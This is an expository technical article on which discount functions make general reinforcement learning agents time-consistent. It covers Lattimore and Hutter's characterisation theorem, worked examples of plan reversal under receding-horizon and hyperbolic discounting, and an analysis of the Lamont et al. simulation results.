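# Which discount functions make general reinforcement learning agents time-consistent

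## The setting: histories, rewards and a discount vector for every age

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent acts step by step and receives a numerical reward after each action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but most versions of the theory do not count all rewards equally. A discount function gives each future reward a weight, which is usually larger for rewards that come sooner. The weights determine how far ahead the agent looks and whether it keeps to its own plans. Under some discount functions, the plan that is best today is no longer best tomorrow, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A discount function is time-consistent if this cannot happen in any environment.

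The economist Robert Strotz asked in 1955 which discount functions make consumers time-consistent. For artificial agents, the central results come from Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, who gave a complete test in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) and reworked and extended it in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). Their setting is broader than the usual one because the environment may respond to everything that has happened so far, and the discount function may change as the agent gets older.

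### Histories, environments and policies

Time runs in steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken.

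That definition assumes very little. Most of reinforcement learning uses the Markov decision process, in which the agent can see the current state of the environment, and the state contains everything from the past that still matters. General reinforcement learning drops this requirement because, as Hutter (2006) explained in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, the real world is not completely observable, and some events in it, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

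A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including unlikely histories and those the agent could reach only by departing from the policy. It therefore specifies much more than a list of intended actions.

To simplify the results, Lattimore and Hutter assume that there are finitely many actions and observations and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For convenience, they also assume that the history and the action determine the reward, so only the observations are random.

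Their first example is a person who eats either pizza or Chinese food every evening, likes pizza better, and dislikes having the same meal twice in a row. On the first evening, pizza brings a reward of 1.0 and Chinese food 0.8. After an evening of pizza, pizza brings 0.7 and Chinese food 0.8. After an evening of Chinese food, pizza brings 1.0 and Chinese food 0.5. So the reward for a meal depends on the history as well as on the meal.

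### Value: expected rewards multiplied by weights

Once the policy and the environment are given, the probability of any particular history follows by multiplying the conditional probabilities step by step. Averaging the reward at each step over all the histories that might occur gives an expected reward sequence, R = (R_1, R_2, R_3, …). A discount vector is a matching list of weights, d = (d_1, d_2, d_3, …), each between 0 and 1. The value of the policy is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, summed:

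V = R_1·d_1 + R_2·d_2 + R_3·d_3 + …

When the agent is at step t, Lattimore and Hutter set the discount vector's entries before t to zero, because the agent can no longer affect those earlier rewards. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

For an example with the two meals, suppose the weights are (1, 1/2, 1/4, 0, 0, …), so that only the first three evenings count. A policy of pizza every evening yields rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, so its value is 1.0 + 0.35 + 0.175 = 1.525. A policy that starts with pizza and then alternates between the meals yields rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, so it has a higher value of 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.65.

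Halving every weight changes the two values to 0.7625 and 0.825, so alternating is still better by the same proportion. Multiplying a discount vector by any positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, which leaves their order unchanged. Two vectors whose weights are in the same ratios therefore lead to the same choices in every environment, and much of the later theory relies on this fact.

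### From Samuelson's model to a vector for every age

The idea of adding up weighted utilities over time usually goes back, in the literature, to Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" of 1937. Lattimore and Hutter write his model, for an agent at step k, as

V_k = d_0·r_k + d_1·r_(k+1) + d_2·r_(k+2) + …

Here the weight depends only on the delay between now and the reward. A reward three steps away has weight d_3 whatever the agent's age.

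Samuelson's own formula was narrower than this. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) quotes the original, in which Samuelson worked in continuous time and multiplied utility by an exponential factor with a constant rate, which he assumed "for simplicity". He wanted to find a way to measure utility, and his treatment of time was a step towards that. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this kind. The version that allows any weight for each delay is a later generalisation that now carries his name.

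Lattimore and Hutter list four consequences of the delay-based model. It cannot distinguish a steady life from one of ups and downs if the weighted sums are equal. In its simple economic versions, how much a person enjoys a meal today does not depend on what they ate yesterday. The discount function cannot change with age. And an agent that maximises its discounted utility may keep changing its plan without any new information. The history-based environment largely removes the first two limits because a reward may depend on everything that came before it, as the pizza example shows. The other two concern the discount weights.

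Hutter had already changed the weights. In the general discounting that he introduced in 2002 and studied further in 2006, each weight belongs to a step of calendar time. The reward at step 100 has the weight γ_100 at whatever age the agent considers it, and the value at step k is

V_k = (γ_k·r_k + γ_(k+1)·r_(k+1) + …) / Γ_k, where Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + …

Dividing by Γ_k, the total weight still to come, keeps the value between 0 and 1. This only rescales the value, so it doesn't change the agent's choices.

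Hutter wanted such weights because they let an agent become more farsighted with age. He defined the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less. With a geometric discount, where each further step multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, the horizon is the same at every age. For γ = 0.95 it is about 14 steps. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the remaining total Γ_k is 1/k, which falls by half when k doubles. The effective horizon at step k is therefore k, so an agent of age 10 looks about 10 steps ahead and an agent of age 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead.

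Lattimore and Hutter's model contains both of these schemes. At each age k, meaning the time step at which the agent is evaluating its future, the agent has its own discount vector d^k. The weight that it puts on the reward at step t is d^k_t, and the value at age k is

V_k = d^k_k·r_k + d^k_(k+1)·r_(k+1) + d^k_(k+2)·r_(k+2) + …

Samuelson's model in its loose form is the case where d^k_t depends only on t − k. Hutter's is the case where d^k_t equals γ_t/Γ_k. The definition allows many other cases, since it does not tie the vector of one age to that of the next. Hutter had also required weights that never increase and have a finite sum, but Lattimore and Hutter drop both conditions. Part of their motive is to describe how people actually plan, since children look a few months or at most years ahead, while adults think of retirement.

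The discount matrix D is the collection of discount vectors, one for each age. Suppose an agent counts only the next two rewards. Its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, …) at age 1, (–, 1, 1, 0, …) at age 2 and (–, –, 1, 1, …) at age 3, where the dashes stand for weights on past rewards, which have no effect. A discount matrix is called sliding if, as in this example, each age uses the same weights as the age before, shifted by one step. The weight d^k_(k+n) that age k puts on a delay of n steps then equals d^1_(1+n), the weight that age 1 puts on the same delay.

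These are the discounts that come up most often, written as the weight at age k on a reward at step t, with t at least k:

| Discount | Weight d^k_t | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^t | 0 < γ < 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)) | κ > 0 |
| Summable hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + κ(t − k))^β | κ > 0, β > 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k; b·δ^(t − k) if t > k | 0 < b < 1, 0 < δ < 1 |
| Receding horizon | 1 if t − k < H; otherwise 0 | H, a whole number of steps |
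| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m; otherwise 0 | m, a calendar step |
| Power | t^(−β) | β > 1 |
| No discounting | 1 | none |

Lattimore and Hutter list all of the formulas except the quasi-hyperbolic discount, and they call the receding horizon the "constant horizon". The quasi-hyperbolic discount is a two-parameter form from economics that treats the present step separately and discounts geometrically afterwards. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) includes it among the models that its reinforcement learning method can handle.

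The hyperbolic curve falls fast at first and slowly later. In Moghimi and colleagues' example with κ = 1, delaying a reward from now to the next step cuts its weight by half, while delaying it from nine steps away to ten cuts its weight by 1/11. A geometric discount cuts the weight by the same fraction at every step.

The hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic and receding-horizon weights are sliding because their formulas contain k and depend on the delay t − k. The fixed-lifetime and power formulas don't contain k, so those weights depend on calendar time alone. Geometric discounting appears in the table as γ^t, but textbooks often write it as γ^(t − k). Both forms lead to identical choices because they differ only by a factor of γ^k, which is constant at any given age. Geometric discounting is therefore both a sliding discount and a calendar-time one, up to scale.

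### When an optimal policy exists

Comparing the optimal policies of different ages makes sense only if there are optimal policies to compare, and with infinitely many steps ahead this is not automatic. Lattimore and Hutter secure it with one further assumption, about the distant future. Fix an age k and its vector d^k. For each step t, consider the value, in expectation, of all the rewards from t onwards, and take the largest amount that any policy could obtain there. As t grows, this largest amount must shrink to zero. In symbols, with the sum running over all histories h of length t − 1:

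lim (t → ∞) sup (over π) Σ_h P(h | π)·V(π, d^k, h) = 0

P is the probability of reaching history h under policy π, and V is the value of continuing with π from there.

The proof treats policies as points in a space, where two policies are close if they agree on all histories up to a late step. Because there are finitely many actions and observations, and the history and action determine the reward, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step. This makes the space compact, which means roughly that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the space. The tail condition makes a policy's value continuous, because two policies that agree until step t can differ in value only through rewards from t onwards, and the condition makes that difference small when t is large. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so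 at least one policy is optimal.

Most discounts satisfy the tail condition automatically. Rewards never exceed 1, so the value still to come after step t is at most the sum of the remaining weights. If the weights have a finite total, this sum tends to zero as t grows, and so does the remaining value, whatever the environment. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.9, the weights from step 100 onwards add up to less than 0.0003. The summable hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic, receding-horizon, fixed-lifetime and power discounts also have finite totals.

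Under plain hyperbolic discounting, or with no discounting, the weights have an infinite sum. With κ = 1, for example, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An environment that gave a reward of 1 at every step would then have infinite value in either case. Using either one therefore requires restricting the theory to environments in which the rewards still obtainable shrink fast enough to keep the value finite.

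An example from Hutter shows what can go wrong without discounting. An agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and taking it at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Acting at step 10 brings 0.9 and acting at step 100 brings 0.99. Waiting longer is always better, but waiting for ever brings nothing, so no policy is best. Hutter summarises this as "Immortal agents are lazy". Under plain hyperbolic discounting, this environment does have a best policy. With κ = 1, the value at age 1 of acting at step k is (k − 1)/k², which is highest at k = 2, where it is 1/4. Hyperbolic discounting and no discounting therefore restrict the environments to different degrees.

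The same example exposes a weakness in the first version of the theory. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter required the tail to vanish for each policy taken by itself. Hutter's environment meets that condition even without discounting, because any given policy either acts at some definite step, after which there is nothing left to gain, or never acts and gains nothing. Yet the environment has no optimal policy, because value is not continuous in the policy. The policies that act at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on come ever closer to the policy that never acts, and their values climb towards 1, but the value of never acting is 0. The later paper instead requires the largest tail over all policies to vanish. At every step some policy still has a reward of almost 1 ahead of it, so the revised condition correctly excludes this environment.

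The extended version also drops the 2011 requirement that each discount vector have at least one positive weight at or after the agent's current age. An agent with a fixed lifetime violates this requirement once it outlives that lifetime, because all its remaining weights are zero. Allowing this case is harmless, since every policy then has value zero and is therefore optimal.

Despite these restrictions, there is a case for doing without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter credit Shane Legg and Hutter with the point that the environment can give smaller rewards for late success, to reflect a preference for early rewards or the risk that comes with delay. This makes a separate discount matrix unnecessary and allows far more complicated preferences about timing. However, an explicit discount lets the designer directly adjust how shortsighted the agent is.

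### Learning does not break a plan

A policy gives an action for every possible history, so it already contains a response to any news the agent might receive. An agent that learns will often do something it did not expect to do, which can look like a change of plan. Suppose an agent means to cross a river by the bridge, finds the bridge closed and takes the ferry. If its policy gave "ferry" for any history in which the bridge turns out to be closed, the agent has followed its policy exactly.

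A plan reversal is a departure from an earlier plan caused by changed discount weights rather than new information. Suppose the best policy by the weights of age 1 was to take the ferry if the bridge was closed. The agent finds the bridge closed, but by the weights of age 2 it now prefers to stay where it is. The earlier plan already covered this history, so the change in preference comes only from the weights.

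This separation holds even if the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, including the probabilities that bridges are closed. An agent that is unsure which environment it faces can give each candidate a prior probability and revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first. In one, a lamp shows green with probability 0.9 at each step, and in the other with probability 0.1. The agent's probability for green at the first step is 0.5. If green appears, the probability of the first candidate rises to 0.9 and that of the second falls to 0.1, so the probability of green at the next step becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

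Under the Bayesian mixture of the candidates, the probability of green is 0.5 at the start and 0.82 after one green. An environment in this model is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation conditional on the history, so the mixture is also an environment. Its conditional probabilities already reflect what the agent learns from each observation. A policy that is optimal for the mixture specifies what to do after green and after any other signal, so an agent that acts on what it has learnt is still following its original plan.

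The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It plans with a mixture of all computable environments, initially giving simpler ones more weight, and updates the mixture as it receives observations. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives AIXI's full decision rule, in which the sum over environments forms a single universal mixture. Definitions of such agents usually use a geometric discount. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, does so in its main text and leaves general discount sequences to an appendix. With other kinds of discount, AIXI is as open to plan reversal as any simpler agent, and its learning is not the cause.

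If the candidates give different rewards after the same history and action, the mixture's reward is uncertain, which violates the assumption, made for convenience, that the history and action determine it. Nothing important changes if rewards take only finitely many values, because there are still only finitely many histories of any given length and the existence proof works as before. The argument also requires the agent to update a fixed prior by Bayes' rule. An agent that revised its beliefs in some other way might abandon a plan for that reason alone, whatever its discount function.

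Learning makes no difference to the question, so the effects of discounting are easiest to see in an agent that has nothing to learn. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated such an agent in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They chose AIμ, the counterpart of AIXI that knows the true environment from the first step, to remove uncertainty about the environment and isolate the effect of the discount function.

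## How receding horizons and hyperbolic discounts reverse plans

The simplest plan reversals can be worked out by hand. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a single reward that grows while it waits. At step t the agent either collects t/(t + 1) and receives nothing afterwards, or waits and receives nothing at that step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

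This is Hutter's example of the lazy immortal agent, shifted by one step. That agent had no best policy without discounting. Under the discounts below, a best plan exists at every age, but some agents still never collect the reward.

### An agent that always waits one more step

Suppose the agent has a receding horizon of 2, so it counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1 it can collect 1/2 or plan to collect 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 the horizon covers steps 2 and 3. The agent can collect 2/3 or plan to collect 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again.

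At step k, the agent compares a reward of k/(k + 1) now with (k + 1)/(k + 2) at the next step. The later reward is always larger, by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never receives anything. The gain from waiting soon becomes tiny. At step 100, the agent passes up a reward of 0.990 for an improvement of about 0.0001.

The plan reverses because the agent changes the weight it gives to the reward at step 3. At age 1 that weight is 0, so collecting at step 2 looks best. At age 2 it is 1, the same as the weight on the reward at step 2. The agent has learnt nothing in between, since it knew from the start what each step would offer.

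A longer horizon doesn't help. With a horizon of 1,000, the agent plans at step 1 to collect at step 1,000, then plans at step 2 to collect at step 1,001, and so it never collects. The only receding-horizon agent that earns anything here has a horizon of 1. It cares only about the current reward, so it takes 1/2 immediately.

A window with a fixed end avoids the problem. An agent that always counts all rewards before step 1,000 waits until step 999 and collects 999/1,000. A deadline in the environment would also work. If the reward disappeared after step 100, the agent with a horizon of 2 would wait until step 100 and then collect 100/101, because waiting longer would earn it nothing.

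A geometric agent stops waiting without any deadline. With a factor of γ = 0.9, these are the values of its options, using the weight γ^t:

| Collect at step | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.492 |

The agent plans to collect 3/4 at step 3, and it does. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 multiplies the value by γ(t + 1)²/(t(t + 2)). This factor is 1.2 at step 1, 1.0125 at step 2 and 0.96 at step 3, so waiting increases the value at the first two steps and reduces it at the third. The factor does not depend on the agent's age, so the agent reaches the same answer at every age. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.999, waits until step 31 and collects 31/32.

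All these agents make a new plan at each step and take its first action, assuming they will follow the rest. This is called a naive policy. The assumption is harmless for the geometric agent but false for the agent with a horizon of 2. Lattimore and Hutter present that agent's behaviour as an example of the worst that time-inconsistent discounting can cause. An agent that predicted its later choices would collect the reward within the first two steps.

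### Where receding horizons occur

Receding horizons are common because planning programs can't search infinitely far ahead. Hutter considered a version of AIXI whose horizon moves forward with the agent. Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Their planning method estimates the value of actions by simulating a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent searches again after each action, so its horizon also moves forward.

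The approximation could still perform well. Lamont and colleagues report that it learnt several key tactics in a modified Pac-Man with 10^60 possible states. A moving window makes reversals possible, but whether they do damage depends on the environment and on the discount inside the window. For example, cutting off a geometric discount does little harm if almost no weight lies beyond the cut.

Programs that play zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, also often search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious time-inconsistency still seems rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay the way their example does. In chess, a win in ten moves is worth no more than a win in five, so a program can't increase its reward by delaying a win. A program that assigns both wins the same value could still delay if it breaks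 ties badly. Game programs also usually estimate the value of the position at the end of the search, and this estimate stands in for later rewards.

This explanation is a conjecture about the structure of games, and it may not apply to other tasks. Many ordinary tasks reward delay, such as deciding when to sell an asset whose price is rising or when to stop improving a design. In such a task, a planner with a short moving window could postpone the final step indefinitely, even though each of its plans would include that step.

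### The switching point under hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic agent never cuts its weights to zero, but it still reverses plans because its impatience depends on how close the rewards are. Suppose it must choose between a reward A after n steps and a larger reward B that comes Δ steps later. With the weight 1/(1 + κ·delay), it prefers B when

B/(1 + κ(n + Δ)) > A/(1 + κn)

Multiplying out gives (B − A)(1 + κn) > AκΔ, and solving for n gives

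n > AΔ/(B − A) − 1/κ

The right-hand side is the switching point. The agent prefers to wait for the larger reward when both rewards are further away than this, and switches to the smaller one once they are closer. If the right-hand side is negative, the agent prefers the larger reward at every distance, so its preference never reverses.

For example, if the choice is between 100 dollars and 110 dollars one day later, and κ = 0.2 per day, the switching point is 100/10 − 1/0.2 = 5 days.

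| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 110 |
| 6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 110 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | either |
| 4 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100 |

Ten days ahead, the agent plans to wait the extra day for 110 dollars, but when the 100 dollars become available, it takes them. Waiting the extra day reduces the larger reward's discounted value by one sixth when the smaller reward is immediate, but by only one eleventh when the smaller reward is five days away. The larger reward is 10% bigger, which exactly makes up for a loss of one eleventh but not one sixth.

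The reversal depends on κ. When κ is below 0.1, the agent in this example always waits for the 110 dollars. Above 0.1, the switching point moves further from the rewards as κ rises, but never more than 10 days away, so even a very impatient agent prefers the larger reward when both are more than 10 days away.

A geometric agent making the same comparison weighs Aγ^n against Bγ^(n + Δ). Dividing both by γ^n leaves A and Bγ^Δ, neither of which depends on the distance n, so the agent's preference can't change as the rewards approach.

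The documentation of pylcm, a Python package for modelling decisions such as how much to save, credits quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with its weights 1, bδ, bδ² and so on, to the economist David Laibson's work of 1997. Two comparisons show the reversal:

- If A is available now, the agent takes it when A > bδ^Δ·B.
- If A is at least one step away, b cancels, and the agent plans to wait for B when A < δ^Δ·B.

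Both conditions hold if A lies between bδ^Δ·B and δ^Δ·B. With b = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, waiting one day for 110 dollars is worth about 98 dollars when the alternative is immediate and about 109 when it isn't, so 100 dollars falls between the two. The agent always switches when the smaller reward becomes available, whereas under hyperbolic discounting it can switch several steps earlier.

In the delay environment, the hyperbolic agent collects earlier than it planned, while the agent with a receding horizon waits longer than it planned. With κ = 0.07, the hyperbolic agent's best plan at steps 1 and 2 is to collect 4/5 at step 4. At step 3, however, collecting 3/4 immediately is worth 0.750 and waiting one more step for 4/5 is worth 0.748, so it collects at step 3. Hyperbolic discounting favors collecting here because it gives extra weight to immediate rewards, whereas a receding horizon favors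 waiting because later rewards become more attractive as they enter the window.

### Reversals in people and pigeons

Researchers turned to hyperbolic curves partly because people make choices that a geometric discount can't explain. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experimental paper by the psychologists Green, Fristoe and Myerson for one such pattern. Many people prefer 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks, but prefer 50 dollars in three years and three weeks to 20 dollars in three years.

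With A = 20 dollars, B = 50 dollars and Δ = 3 weeks, the switching formula gives a switching point of 2 − 1/κ weeks. A hyperbolic agent takes the 20 dollars now only if this number is positive, so κ must be greater than 0.5 per week. Any such agent also prefers to wait for the 50 dollars when the choice is three years away, because the switching point is always less than two weeks. A geometric agent that took 20 dollars now would also take 20 dollars in three years.

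The fit requires people to be very impatient, since a three-week delay must remove more than 60% of the money's value. The answers also describe preferences held at one moment about two pairs of dates. They are evidence that today's discount curve isn't geometric, but they don't show anyone changing a plan as time passes. To predict that change, we must also assume that in three years people will apply the same curve, measured from the new present. If their weights were instead attached to calendar dates, they could give both answers today and still choose the 50 dollars when the time came.

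An experiment with pigeons comes closer to demonstrating a reversal, because it offered the same birds a choice at two moments. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave the birds a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key, and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most pecked the key on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour earlier in the trial. Pecking it prevented the small-reward key from appearing, so the bird had to wait for the larger reward.

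Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked the earlier key, and they stopped when pecking it no longer removed the option of taking the smaller, immediate reward. These birds apparently preferred the larger reward while both were delayed, but would have taken the smaller one when it was immediate. New information is unlikely to explain this change in preference, because the trials repeated the same arrangement many times. The evidence comes from only three birds, however, and the other seven may have preferred the small reward all along or failed to learn what the earlier key did.

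### A simulated agent that procrastinates

Lamont and colleagues looked for plan reversals by adding general discount functions to AIXIjs, a platform for simulating reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. They tested an approximation of AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, in a small deterministic setting.

The agent has two actions at every step. One gives a reward of 4 immediately and sends the agent back to the start. The other gives no reward until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always pursued the delayed reward received 33,000 in total, while one that always took the instant reward received 792.

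The program planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, uses the results to estimate each action's value, and takes more of its later samples from the promising actions. An exploration constant controls how often it tries the others. For the geometric and hyperbolic agents, the search looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples and an exploration constant of 0.01. For the power agent, it looked 7 steps ahead and used 100,000 samples and a constant of 0.001. The constant was smaller because the power weights become very small as the agent ages, and more exploration would have obscured the differences between actions.

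These were the results in the full paper:

| Discount | Settings | Behaviour | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | Instant reward up to 0.4; erratic at 0.5; delayed reward from 0.6 | None |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 | Instant reward up to 1.8; delayed reward above 1.8 | 200 at κ = 1.8, otherwise none |
| Power | β = 1.01 | Instant reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then the delayed reward | None |

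The agent with κ = 1.8 made the same plan at every step, which the program recorded as 0111111000. A 0 stands for the instant reward and a 1 for a step towards the delayed one. The agent planned to take one instant reward, spend six steps earning the 1,000, then return to instant rewards. It therefore took the instant reward throughout the run, while always planning to start on the larger one at the next step. Lamont and colleagues describe this as eternal procrastination. They attribute the plan's last three zeros to the search horizon, which was too short to include a second delayed reward.

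The power agent earned a total reward of 15,412, which is possible within 200 steps only if it collected 15 delayed rewards and 103 instant ones. Lamont and colleagues attribute its change of behaviour to its growing effective horizon. An agent can become more farsighted in this way without reversing its plans, because power discounting attaches weights to fixed time steps, and the ratios between those weights stay the same as the agent ages.

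At each step, the program read the agent's plan from the search tree by following the actions with the highest estimated value. It counted the agent's next action as inconsistent if that action differed from the planned one. Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier, because plans are often unreliable near the search horizon and comparisons with older plans would have produced false alarms.

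They acknowledge that an action can pass this test and still contradict an older plan. The choice between 100 and 110 dollars shows how this can happen. Six days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the 110 dollars. The day before the 100 dollars become available, it plans to take them instead. The next day it takes them, as it had planned the day before. This action would pass the test, although it reverses the agent's original plan.

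Procrastination is the easiest kind of inconsistency for this test to detect, because each action contradicts the plan the agent made just before it. Finding no inconsistent actions at the other hyperbolic settings is therefore weak evidence that those agents kept to their plans. The test also found no inconsistent actions at γ = 0.5, where the geometric agent sometimes switched between its two ways of behaving.

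The program ignored everything beyond its search horizon, so even the "geometric" agent had a receding horizon of 10 steps. At γ = 1.0 it had no other discounting. Starting on the delayed reward immediately is then worth 1,000 plus four instant rewards, or 1,016 in total. Taking one instant reward first and then starting is also worth 1,016, because it only moves one of the four to the front. The agent did pursue the delayed reward at this setting, but under its discount weights, it had no reason to start now instead of at the next step.

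### Reported thresholds that the formulas do not reproduce

The procrastinating plan makes sense under hyperbolic discounting, but the κ values reported for each behavior don't match the printed formula. The delayed reward arrives after five steps, so at κ = 1 it is worth 1,000/6, or about 167, while ten instant rewards are worth only about 12 in total. The agent should pursue the delayed reward, yet the full paper reports that it always took the instant one. A larger κ should also make the agent more impatient, but it reportedly became farsighted only when κ rose above 1.8.

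The formula gives these values for three possible plans over the 10-step search horizon:

| κ | Start now (1111110000) | Take 4, then start (0111111000) | Always take 4 (0000000000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 |
| 3.0 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 |
| 9.0 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 5.2 |

Starting now is best at every setting that Lamont and colleagues tried. Waiting one step to start gains an immediate reward of 4 but gives up a reward of 4 six steps away, for a net gain of 4 − 4/(1 + 6κ). It also moves the reward of 1,000 from five steps away to six, which lowers its discounted value by 1,000/(1 + 5κ) − 1,000/(1 + 6κ). The gain exceeds this loss when 24(1 + 5κ) > 1,000, that is, when κ is greater than about 8.1.

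For every κ above 8.1, the formula gives the same best plan that the simulation found at κ = 1.8, and predicts that the agent will procrastinate for ever. This supports the claim that hyperbolic discounting can cause procrastination, but the simulation found it only at κ = 1.8, which is outside the formula's range. Under the formula, a plan of only instant rewards is also never the best one, although the full paper reports that plan for the lower settings.

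Counting delays differently doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If the first reward had a delay of one step instead of zero, then for every positive κ, starting now would be better than postponing by one step. The search is also unlikely to have missed the delayed reward, because it used 10,000 samples, and an agent choosing between the two actions at random would take the required action six times in a row once in 64 attempts on average.

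The published accounts also disagree. In the short conference version, Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was farsighted for κ below 1.8 and took the instant reward for κ of 1.8 or more, the reverse of the full paper's result. This direction fits the formula, since more impatient agents take the instant reward. The threshold still doesn't fit, because at κ = 1.8 starting now is worth about 101 and postponing about 89. On their conference poster, they again give κ = 1.8 as the only inconsistent setting.

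The geometric results have a smaller problem of the same kind. At γ = 0.5, the delayed reward is worth about 31, and the six instant rewards it replaces are worth about 8. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent was erratic there because the two policies had nearly equal values, but these values are far apart. At γ = 0.4, the delayed reward is still worth more, about 10 to 7, yet the agent took the instant one. By the formula, the agent should switch from instant to delayed rewards at about γ = 0.36. One extra step of delay would explain the behaviour at 0.4 but not at 0.5, and the total of 33,000 in 200 steps fits a six-step cycle, which has no extra step.

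The power agent's early behaviour is just as hard to explain. At age 1, the weight t^(−1.01) makes the delayed reward worth about 164 and seven instant rewards together worth about 10. The comparison favours the delayed reward even more as the agent ages. A growing effective horizon can't explain why the agent took the instant reward for the first 100 steps, because its horizon was already long enough at the first step. The shrinking power weights don't explain it either, because they should make the search less reliable late in the run, when the agent behaved farsightedly.

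These discrepancies don't affect the theory of time consistency, but they mean the simulation's thresholds can't be used as evidence of how impatient a hyperbolic agent must be before it procrastinates. The run at κ = 1.8 still shows a planning program postponing a valuable task at every step, as the theory predicts for some agents.

The cause could lie in the discount function as programmed, the search, or the labelling of the results. This can be checked with the public source code for Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, which includes a function for running repeated experiments and saving their results. The full paper identifies the version of the code used for the hyperbolic experiments and warns that later versions may need different search settings. A rerun at κ = 1 that recorded the discount weights and the search's value estimates would show whether the program was using the printed formula.

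## The test for time consistency: one discount curve up to scale

In every reversal so far, the agent changed the relative weights it gave to rewards at different steps. With a receding horizon of 2, for example, it gave the reward at step 3 no weight at age 1 and full weight at age 2. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a discount is time-consistent exactly when the agent keeps the same relative weights on future rewards throughout its life.

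### What the definition compares

Take an age k and a history h. Some policies have the highest value from h onwards by the weights d^k, and there may be several of them because of ties. Write Π*(d^k, h) for the set of all these policies. A discount matrix D is time-consistent if

Π*(d^k, h) = Π*(d^j, h)

in every environment, for every pair of ages k and j, and from every history h whose next step is no earlier than k or j.

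The restriction on histories is necessary. Suppose the only reward is a reward of 1 at step 1, which the agent can collect or refuse. Only collecting is optimal under the age 1 weights. The age 2 weights exclude step 1, so refusing is also optimal under them. If we compared policies from step 1, the two sets of optimal policies would differ, and even geometric discounting would count as inconsistent. The sets are the same from step 2 onwards. Lattimore and Hutter included this restriction in their 2011 definition. They left it out of the definition in the later paper, but the proof there still relies on it.

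The two papers also treat ties differently. The 2011 definition compares one optimal policy for each age, chosen by an arbitrary rule if several are equally good. An agent could then count as inconsistent just because it broke a tie differently at ages 1 and 2. The later definition avoids this by comparing the full sets of optimal policies.

### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem states that D is time-consistent if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

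d^k_t = α_k·d^1_t for all t ≥ k

A discount passes the test if, for every age k, the weights at age k from step k onwards are the weights at age 1 multiplied by a single number. Dividing the weight at age k by the weight at age 1 must therefore give the same ratio at each of these steps. Each age only needs to be compared with age 1, because if the weights at two ages are both positive multiples of those at age 1, they are also multiples of each other.

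The condition can also be stated in terms of exchange rates. For an early step s and a later step t, d^k_t/d^k_s is the reward at step s that the agent at age k would accept in place of a reward of 1 at step t. The ratios between ages are constant exactly when these exchange rates do not change as the agent ages. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) described consistency as requiring that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 be the same in 1957 as in 1956. A person who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between those two years will then choose the same division a year later.

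In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter required only that α_k be a real number, which was enough because they also required every discount vector to have a positive weight ahead. When they dropped the second requirement, they had to require that α_k be positive. Otherwise, an agent could reach age 2, lose all interest in rewards, and still pass the test with α_2 = 0.

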